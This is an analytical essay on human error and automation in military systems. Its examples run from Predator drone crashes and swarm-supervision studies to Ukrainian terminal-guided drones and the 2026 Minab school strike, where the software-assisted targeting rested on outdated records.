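Predator and Reaper drones fly with no one aboard, but keeping one patrol going for 24 hours took four aircraft and 210 people, according to a 2014 study cited by Elish. Of those people, 61 worked near the area of operations and 149 worked in the United States.

The seats in the control station account for surprisingly few of these people. A forum user, dimsum, in *USAF Proposes Single-Operator MQ-9 Cockpit*, reposted a 2015 trade report that 60 continuous patrols required about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators. That is about 33 people per patrol:

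- pilots and sensor operators: 2,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 33
- share of the 210 people: 33 ÷ 210 ≈ 16%

The two counts come from different sources and may not cover exactly the same jobs. But if they are roughly right, a machine that replaced every pilot and sensor operator would leave about five-sixths of the workforce in place, including the mechanics who repair the aircraft and the analysts who interpret the video.

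These figures do not show that drones need more people than crewed aircraft. A crewed aircraft also needs mechanics, and if it sent back video around the clock, people would have to watch that too. A fair comparison would count the people needed for each hour of surveillance, and drones might well need fewer. Automation can also eliminate particular jobs. The trade report describes an Air Force proposal to redesign the station for a single operator, which could reduce the number of sensor operators needed by hundreds.

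The 2016 argument is better supported in its claim that armed forces plan badly for the people they will need. Elish notes that the Air Force cut its planned number of drone flights in 2015 because it had too few trained pilots. In a survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The researchers linked stress and exhaustion more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. Tired crews do not necessarily crash. The Air Force attributes fewer than 4% of all mishaps to fatigue in its records, although more than half of those occurred between 1 and 7 a.m.

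### The lever at Nogales

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to one lever. The aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, but it was the same type as the Air Force's Reaper, and an employee of its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it.

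The control station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
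|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

A camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, from Aviation Accident Summaries, reproduces the board's account and is also a source for the following sequence.

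1. Shortly after the pilot began his second shift at 3 a.m., a screen on his console went blank and then came back with frozen data. He decided to move control to the camera console.
2. The checklist told him to match the levers on the two consoles before the transfer, which meant pushing the camera console's condition lever forward. He was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and left the lever in the middle.
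3. When he transferred control, the lever stopped controlling the iris and started controlling the engine. Its middle position closed the fuel valve, and the engine stopped.
4. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display at the camera console did not show engine data, because camera operators had no use for them. Another display mixed engine faults with other warnings in no order of priority, and one tone served for every fault.
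5. He concluded that the second console had frozen too. He and a technician deliberately cut the radio link so that the aircraft would fly a stored emergency route by itself.
6. The route began with a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without an engine. The aircraft, now on battery power, shut down its satellite link and its transponder to save electricity. It glided down out of radio contact and hit the ground.

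This was an unusually pure mode error, because the pilot did not move the lever at all. It happened because the software assigned two jobs to the lever, so a position that was correct for the camera became a command to stop the engine when control was transferred. Changing seats in an ordinary two-seat aeroplane does not normally alter the fuel setting.

The emergency route then made recovery harder. It was meant for an aircraft that had lost its radio link but still had a working engine, and nobody had programmed the aircraft to reopen the fuel valve. The aircraft had just shut down the satellite system that its automatic ignition needed. The board judged that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. His instructor, who came in after the technician had cut the link, saw that the controls were in the wrong positions.

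The NTSB included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence in the probable cause. Faulting the pilot seems fair but incomplete. The checklist was at the console and would have prevented the crash, but he had only 27 hours on the Predator B. He had 519 on the older Predator, whose console had no condition lever, and his training records listed no specific practice in switching consoles. A trainee official had approved him orally, on condition that an instructor was in the room. The instructor was in a building across the tarmac, and the pilot telephoned him for advice.

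The organisation had also led its staff to treat frozen consoles as routine. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice on the day of the flight, and staff cleared the lockups by restarting the system. Each successful restart made the next lockup look less dangerous, even though nobody had found the cause. Before take-off, a technician had fixed a fault by swapping circuit boards between the two consoles, partly because there were hardly any spares. The investigating board warned that this could move a fault to the backup console.

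This particular error was also foreseeable. In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew flying a very similar aircraft accidentally shut down its engine after switching positions, but managed to restart it. So the NTSB's first recommendation to the border agency was to change the equipment to make accidental shutdowns impossible, and improving pilots' emergency skills came much further down the list. After the crash there was a proposal to block the transfer whenever the levers disagreed, so that a machine would do the check the pilot had forgotten. The board could not judge how well the change worked because the agency and manufacturer had not released the details.

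The crash also illustrates the risk of saving on crew. The board thought one pilot might manage routine flights but could quickly be overloaded in an emergency, and it recommended having a backup pilot readily available. A second pilot will have little to do on most nights, so the post will always be easy to cut. Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, quotes the board's chairman, Mark Rosenker, as saying that "the pilot is still the pilot", whether at a remote console or in a cockpit.

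### What accident records can show

A single crash cannot show how common an error is. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, evaluated all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents reported to the Air Force Safety Center in fiscal years 1997 to 2005 to see whether the same chains of causes recurred, as a well-known theory of accidents predicts. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a standard scheme that separates a person's unsafe act from the conditions that led to it, the supervision and the influence of the wider organisation. At Nogales, for example, the unsafe act was the skipped lever check, and the conditions included poor warnings.

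A database of this kind contains only flights on which something went wrong. It can show that crews often make a certain mistake before a crash, but not how often other crews make the same mistake and recover, or whether an older, less automated aircraft would have done better.

Later data suggest that the control station contributed to crews' errors. In 88 Air Force mishaps from 2006 to 2011 that involved human error, the kinds of error did not differ significantly between the Predator and the Reaper, except in one factor, organisational climate. The two aircraft have different engines and very different performance, but could use the same ground control station. This fits Endsley's criticism, although the crews also had much the same training and schedules.

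In the early 2000s, some drones had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline civil flying. By the early 2010s, the Air Force's lifetime rates had fallen to 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper. The border agency's Predator Bs had a rate of about 53 between 2006 and 2010. The difference suggests that accident rates depend on the operator as well as the aircraft. However, the agency's fleet was small, so a few crashes could produce a very high rate, and the two organisations may not count accidents in the same way. All these figures are too old to describe the Reaper fleet of 2026.

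The share of accidents that investigators attribute to people is even harder to interpret, because it can rise when the aircraft becomes more reliable. Estimates for different drones range from 21% to 68%, and technical failures have historically been the largest cause. If a fleet has 60 technical accidents and 40 human ones, and engineers then prevent 40 of the technical ones, the human share rises from 40% to 67%, even though crews make as many errors as before and the total has fallen by 40%.

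### Why landing is easier to automate than a mission

Some of the clearest crew errors happened near the runway. In November 2004 a Predator pilot decided to land immediately after a navigation fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot error caused Predator crash* (2005) reports that the pilot did not switch off the airspeed hold, an automatic function, as the landing checklist required, and the aircraft crashed near the runway. In August 2006 another pilot pressed the wrong switch while trying to retract the landing gear and shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. In November 2006 a border agency pilot steered a Predator B off the side of a runway after a fault altered the camera view he was using to land.

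Automating the whole take-off or landing could remove each of these slips, because the pilot would no longer have to choose between neighbouring switches or rely on a camera picture to stay on the runway. The US Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, while Air Force pilots landed their Predators by hand. The Air Force has since adopted automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper, which can also reduce the number of pilots it needs at forward bases.

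Most published accident rates are per flight hour, but landing risk depends on the number of landings, so these rates can mislead about the benefit of automatic landing. Suppose two types of drone each crash on one landing in 10,000. Over 100,000 flight hours, the first flies 14-hour missions, makes about 7,100 landings and has 0.7 landing accidents. The second flies two-hour missions, makes 50,000 landings and has five. The second has seven times as many landing accidents per flight hour, although its landings are equally safe. A fair test of automatic landing would compare accidents per landing, preferably for the same aircraft on similar runways and in similar weather.

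Still, automation should do well at landing. Designers can specify in advance that the aircraft should touch down on a known strip, within a known range of speeds. Instruments can measure how far it deviates from the planned path, and engineers can simulate thousands of landings, including ones with crosswinds and failed sensors. People have to supervise each landing for only minutes, so they can stay vigilant throughout.

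A surveillance mission has none of these advantages. The border agency's aircraft typically flew for 14 hours, and a military crew may spend that long watching a village while commanders change what they want to know. No instrument can determine whether a man carrying something is a fighter or a farmer. The autopilot can keep the aircraft over the area, but the crew must still decide what to look at, whom to believe and when to act. Automating the flying leaves the crew with long periods of monitoring and more people to coordinate with, and both create opportunities for error that a pilot busy with the controls would not have.

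Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to ranking a whole system by its autonomy applies well to the Reaper. An aircraft that lands itself can be safer at landing but harder to supervise during the rest of the flight. Matching two levers before transferring control is also a well-defined task, so it was a mistake to rely on a hurried pilot to remember it at three in the morning.

Automatic landing does leave one difficult task behind, which is to land by hand when the system fails. The navigation fault of 2004 is the sort of failure that might disable it. Suppose that practised pilots crash on 1 landing in 1,000. An automatic system crashes on 1 in 10,000 but is unavailable for 1% of landings, and pilots who have lost their skill crash on 1 in 100 of those. These rates are invented, but they show how the total can fall while a new problem appears:

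- automatic landings: 0.99 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.0001
- landings by out-of-practice pilots: 0.01 × 1/100 = 0.0001
- total: about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

In this example, automation cuts accidents by 80%, so refusing it to preserve pilots' skills would be a mistake. But half of the remaining accidents occur in the 1% of landings that pilots still fly by hand. Regular simulator practice that halved the pilots' error rate would prevent a quarter of the remaining accidents, so the training is worthwhile even though pilots rarely land by hand.

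## Autonomous boats and groups of drones under one operator

A Reaper crew operates a single aircraft. The US military also wants vehicles that navigate by themselves, so that one person can oversee a group. The operator steers less and spends more time deciding which vehicle needs attention. They also depend on software and radio links that the vehicles share, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

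### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

Ukraine's drone boats have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They cost about $250,000 each, and operators steer most of them by remote control. The US Navy is attempting the harder task of building a fleet that can move in swarms without human command, using boats that cost up to a few million dollars each. In August 2025 David Jeans of Reuters reported that two of the Navy's tests that summer had ended in accidents.

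In July, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly off the coast of California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

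Some weeks earlier, in a separate test, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. The pause suggests that the unit suspected the software, but it doesn't establish that the software was at fault. L3Harris says it stands behind its product.

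| | Collision | Capsize |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One boat stalled, and officials were working on a glitch. Reuters does not explain why the other boat failed to avoid it. | The vessel accelerated under tow. |
| Operator's command | Reuters does not report who, if anyone, was controlling the moving boat. | Reuters does not report whether anyone sent a command. |
| Procedure | A boat was still travelling fast near one that had broken down. | People were towing a vessel that could still move under its own power. |

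The procedures are easiest to judge because they would have mattered whatever the software did. If the testers had stopped every other boat when the first one stalled, they would probably have prevented the collision. A physical engine cut-off would have made the tow much safer.

A breakdown between two companies' software is also a likely source of operator error. If one program decides where the boat should go and another runs the engine, a failed connection between them may leave the operator's screen showing the boat as stopped while the engine controller still has an old order to go forward. The operator could then approve a tow, or give a command that would be correct if the display were accurate. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it would fit a description that lists both software and human error as causes.

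### Anduril's test failures

The Navy had already had trouble with a larger group in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the company, relays the details. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at over a dozen. Personnel towed the boats ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

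A boat that stops when something is wrong will drift, and other boats can run into it, as one did in July. Stopping is therefore a less sensible default at sea than it is for a robot in a warehouse. It might be better to hold position or move slowly out of the way, although a boat that can't determine its position may be unable to do either.

Anduril's aircraft failed too. In November 2025 a military plane released one of its Altius drones over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, according to an Air Force test summary quoted in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, had fallen out of control during US Army training in Germany in January.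 These look like failures of the aircraft rather than of their supervisors, so they reveal less about operator error than the idled boats do.

Anduril replied that systems improve through such failures. Its spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. In a blog post, the company described failures as "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process", according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025).

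The reply is persuasive about the Altius. A crash on a test range is a fairly cheap way to discover a fault, and a company whose prototypes never crashed would probably be testing them too gently. But judging the drone's reliability from the hours flown also requires the number of failures, which Reuters could not determine, according to the text of its story on LexisNexis.

The reply is less convincing for the boats. In a follow-up report on the May exercise, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. If the sailors were right, they began the exercise with a false idea of what the boats could do, and learning from the failure afterwards does not excuse that.

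### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions.

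fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a drone can manage for 110 seconds unattended and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the estimate is:

(110 + 10) ÷ 10 = 12 drones

Each drone takes up 10 seconds of the operator's time in every 120, so she could handle at most 12 if everything went smoothly, and a sensible commander would give her fewer.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that the two quantities in the formula affect each other, so a more independent robot does not always allow a bigger group. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may work alone for longer, but take so long to instruct that the operator gains nothing. Interaction time also rises as the group grows, because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. If interaction time rises from 10 seconds to 15, fan-out falls to (110 + 15) ÷ 15, or about eight.

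Neglect time also depends partly on the operator's trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits it into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control. The less accurate the operator's estimate, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

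Both mistakes, under-trust and over-trust, waste vehicles, and planners can calculate how many. If the operator thinks a drone can manage alone for only 50 seconds, she checks it too early and can run only six drones, or (50 + 10) ÷ 10. If she thinks it can manage for 170 seconds, she returns to each of her 12 drones every 180 seconds, but each works acceptably for only 120 of those seconds, so on average only eight are doing their job at any time.

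### When several vehicles need help at once

The figure of 12 also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives about two drones waiting at any moment, each for an average of 23 seconds. A 23-second wait may be acceptable for drones photographing rooftops, but a boat travelling at 15 metres a second covers almost 350 metres in that time.

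Shared faults are much worse. Suppose a jammer or a software error stops all 12 vehicles together:

- If each still needs 10 seconds, the last one waits 11 × 10 = 110 seconds.
- If each needs a minute, because the operator has to work out what went wrong, the last one waits 11 × 60 = 660 seconds, or 11 minutes.

The failure of the Lattice boats was of this kind. A fault that idles a dozen boats at once gives their operator a dozen emergencies, however many boats she can normally manage. Giving her half as many boats would leave her fewer emergencies to handle, but a single command that puts every boat in a safe state would help more, provided it does not rely on the software that failed.

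### The OFFSET field study

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger groups in a programme called OFFSET. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at a US Army training town at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one of the two teams and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

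The commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed small drones and wheeled robots on a three-dimensional model of the town. To search a building, the commander chose a "tactic" from a menu, and software picked suitable nearby vehicles, which then planned their own routes. Printed tags represented bombs, enemies and civilians, so the vehicles could recognise them easily. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition might increase a commander's workload.

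They collected data on 12 shifts. Four moved to a hotel conference room because of rain, and all the vehicles in those shifts were simulated. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their own workload.

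The score was rough. An eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the team estimated visual workload with a model of a different job, supervising a single drone. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rate and breathing, which made the job look more physically demanding than it was. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system.

The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1% (the paper prints 3.2%). Each estimate covered five seconds, so they were overloaded for about 31 minutes in 17 hours. On the day distinguished visitors watched, the team tried to launch 91 real vehicles at once. In the first 35 minutes, 70 of the 432 estimates, or 16%, showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to under 5%.

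The longest episode came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when the mobile network linking the vehicles kept failing. For most of that time, the commander was trying to direct just 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, real drones began falling out of the sky in high wind, and the commander could not order them home until position data resumed. The other commander recalled that "we were flying blind" when giving orders with a display at least half a minute out of date.

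Automatic assignment could also cause trouble when real and simulated drones were mixed, because the software assigned either kind. At one point a commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake might launch a real one near the safety crew. Both commanders found choosing individual vehicles laborious. An operator who cannot rely on the software has to check vehicles sooner and spend longer on each, and under the fan-out formula both changes reduce the number of vehicles one person can control.

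Shifts with a single commander exceeded 100 vehicles only by adding simulated ones, which never blocked one another's way as the real ones did. On the last day the team deployed 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared them. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and relayed messages, so, as with the Reaper, counting only the people at the controls understates how many the system needs.

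The study still provides decent evidence that a trained person can direct a very large group as long as the software and network are working. It provides little evidence about error, because Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload and did not count wrong decisions. A commander with a moderate workload can still send drones to the wrong building. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step and not "a final solution". The other OFFSET team, which describes its system in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

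A group can also change size during a mission, for example when an operator takes over a colleague's drones. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but after a small reduction people still felt the workload of the larger group. When the group grew by eight, accuracy was lower than for a group that had been the same size all along. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and software could flag most missing drones automatically. Still, the result suggests that an operator is less likely to notice a fault just after she receives a whole group at once, which would probably happen during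 an emergency.

### Drones that guide themselves to the target

In Ukraine, automation has taken over a much narrower task, steering attack drones at the end of their flight. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video from its camera, and radio jamming can cut the link before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone's computer steers towards it. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, the computer takes over for the last several hundred metres and can lock on to vehicles or people. Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for small quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

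Some long-range drones also navigate by themselves before that stage. When jammers block GPS, the drones can still find their way by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls all this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A person still normally chooses what to attack.

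Terminal guidance removes two common causes of failure. The drone can continue its attack after losing its signal, as a Russian intercept of one drone's video shows (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*). Unskilled pilots also don't have to fly the difficult final approach themselves.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also says units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree, since a 15% success rate means about seven drones per success and a 75% rate means about 1.3.

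These figures do not come from a controlled comparison, however. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews, including some with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high success rates. Units may also have used the better drones on easier targets. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 times (70 ÷ 20) to eight times (80 ÷ 10). It adds that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". Even if the true improvement is half as large as reported, it is a strong example of automation reducing failures.

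Experience in Ukraine also counts against part of the 2016 argument by Hoffman and colleagues, who called it a myth that automation reduces the need for training. CSIS reports that soldiers can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The task probably explains the difference. Steering at a marked object for half a minute is simple to specify, and when the drone fails, the unit usually loses only a cheap machine. A Patriot crew has to supervise many kinds of decision for hours, and its failures can kill allied airmen. The saving in training time in Ukraine may also shrink if guidance stops working and the new operators cannot fly by hand, which may be why drone schools still teach manual flying as well.

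Terminal guidance also introduces errors, because the computer may follow the wrong object. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and performed poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Both reports describe fairly early versions, and a few bad cases cannot establish a failure rate.

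The operator may also mark the wrong target. This becomes more likely when the software finds targets she cannot make out herself, because she then has little basis for rejecting its suggestion. Radio Svoboda's Vasyl Martyshchenko (2026) quotes an admirer of the technology who says the software can frame a target from a kilometre away that the operator may not even see.

Better guidance turns more of these mistakes into hits. Suppose operators choose the wrong target in two of every 100 attacks. If 15% of attacks succeed, those two mistakes lead to an average of 0.3 mistaken hits, and if 75% succeed, they lead to 1.5. The ratio of mistaken to correct hits is the same in both cases, so an army that launches fewer drones to destroy the same number of targets makes no more mistaken hits than before. If it launches as many drones as before, it makes five times as many mistaken hits.

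Jamming can also prevent an operator from correcting a mistake. Ukrainian practice lets operators override the drone's autonomous functions, but an override needs a working link. Before terminal guidance, a drone that lost its link usually missed, whereas a drone with terminal guidance can continue to the target without one. At 30 metres a second, a drone takes about 33 seconds to cover a kilometre. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target during that time, an operator who has lost the link cannot steer the drone away.

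Another way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so she can steer, or change her mind, until impact. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia and Ukraine both turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 after having trouble with machine learning. The pilot stays in control, but she is busy with one drone for the whole flight. If drones can finish the attack by themselves, an operator can mark a target and move on to the next drone. This makes larger groups possible but leaves her less time to notice that a target was wrong.

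## AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike, 2026

The pilot of a Ukrainian attack drone marks one target at a time and usually sees it on a screen. In a large air campaign, officers approve hundreds of targets a day that they know mainly from databases, satellite images and written summaries. They increasingly rely on software to assemble this material. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

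US records still described the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. Officials and journalists broadly agree on this, but they disagree about whether the targeting software made people less likely to notice the error.

### How Maven builds a target list

The US military's main targeting program is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, which means that it recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the decision. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the system now works:

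1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems.
2. A language model helps users search this material. From late 2024 the model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Users can ask for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance.
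3. For each target, the software proposes a unit to attack it, a direction of attack and a munition.
4. A commander reviews the proposal and can choose the strike package by clicking on the same screen.
5. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much the language model contributed in Iran. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets and only helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be true if Claude mostly retrieved and ranked sites already in US databases. In that case, the accuracy of its lists would have depended on the accuracy of those records.

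In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) says the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In 2024, for example, Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, identified as a 20-year-old student. The base at Minab, by contrast, was a deliberate target, meaning a fixed site that planners choose in advance. Albergotti thinks it likely came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades.

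### What people are meant to check

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains. In the US targeting process, most of this work happens during a phase called target development. Officers must consult all available intelligence and confirm a site's current use instead of accepting an inherited label, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike.

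For a deliberate target, there should be several chances to catch a mistake:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the record of the site and its classification.
- If that record is old, intelligence officers should update it with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.
- A step called target vetting tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.
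- Military lawyers at each level of command confirm that the target is lawful.
- In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look over the targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel.

Many people have to miss a wrong label before it leads to a strike, but many of them may be reading the same record. A lawyer who sees "naval facility" will conclude that the target is lawful, and Just Security points out that such a review could not have exposed the mistake. Albergotti similarly argues that the final reviewers had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared old and new pictures. The approvals were no more independent than the readings from two Patriot batteries near Karbala, which both showed a missile that did not exist.

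### How the school kept its military label

Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the school building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the nearby watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. The school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

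The building could be identified as a school from public sources. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the children.

An American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database.

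That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so someone had to transfer the analyst's finding from one system to the other manually. This task, still left to people, was as easy to forget as moving the IFF range gate on USS Vincennes.

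Old imagery is a weaker explanation than it sounds. The Decoder reports that the military used seven-year-old images. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least two years after a play area became visible on Google Earth, and a reviewer who studied them should have had doubts. Reviewers seem more likely to have relied on the label, or to have looked for signs of a naval base and seen those of the base next door.

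DIA had also concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than the Iranian navy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

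The United States made much the same mistake without modern AI in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

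In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. This is harder to blame on old databases. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to verify the intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to an account carried by Egypt Independent, two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

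Dismissing the alerts may have seemed reasonable if they were common. Nobody has reported how many targets carried a warning about old intelligence, but as a hypothetical example, suppose 400 of 1,000 did, and four of those 400 sites had since become civilian. An officer who ignored every warning would be right about 99% of the flagged targets, but would approve strikes on four civilian sites like the one in Minab. Postponing strikes on fixed targets that were not urgent would have been a sensible response to so many alerts. A strike on a naval building that had stood in the same place for years could probably have waited another day while someone checked the target again.

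### The strike and its victims

The children were at school on 28 February because it was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m., and a local source told Amnesty International that staff started calling parents at around 10 (*Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11.16, according to Airwars (2026).

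After the first explosion, the principal moved a group of pupils to a prayer room, and another missile hit that room. The UN mission counted two cruise missiles, while Just Security counted three and raised the question of whether anyone reassessed the target between them. A teacher remembered less than a minute between the first two strikes. If she is right, there was almost certainly no time to reassess, and any useful check had to come before launch.

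Airwars identified the dead by name and independently reached the same totals as the UN mission. It counted 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials first gave higher figures, up to 175. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. A UN communication in July still cited at least 168 deaths, but did not present this as a final count.

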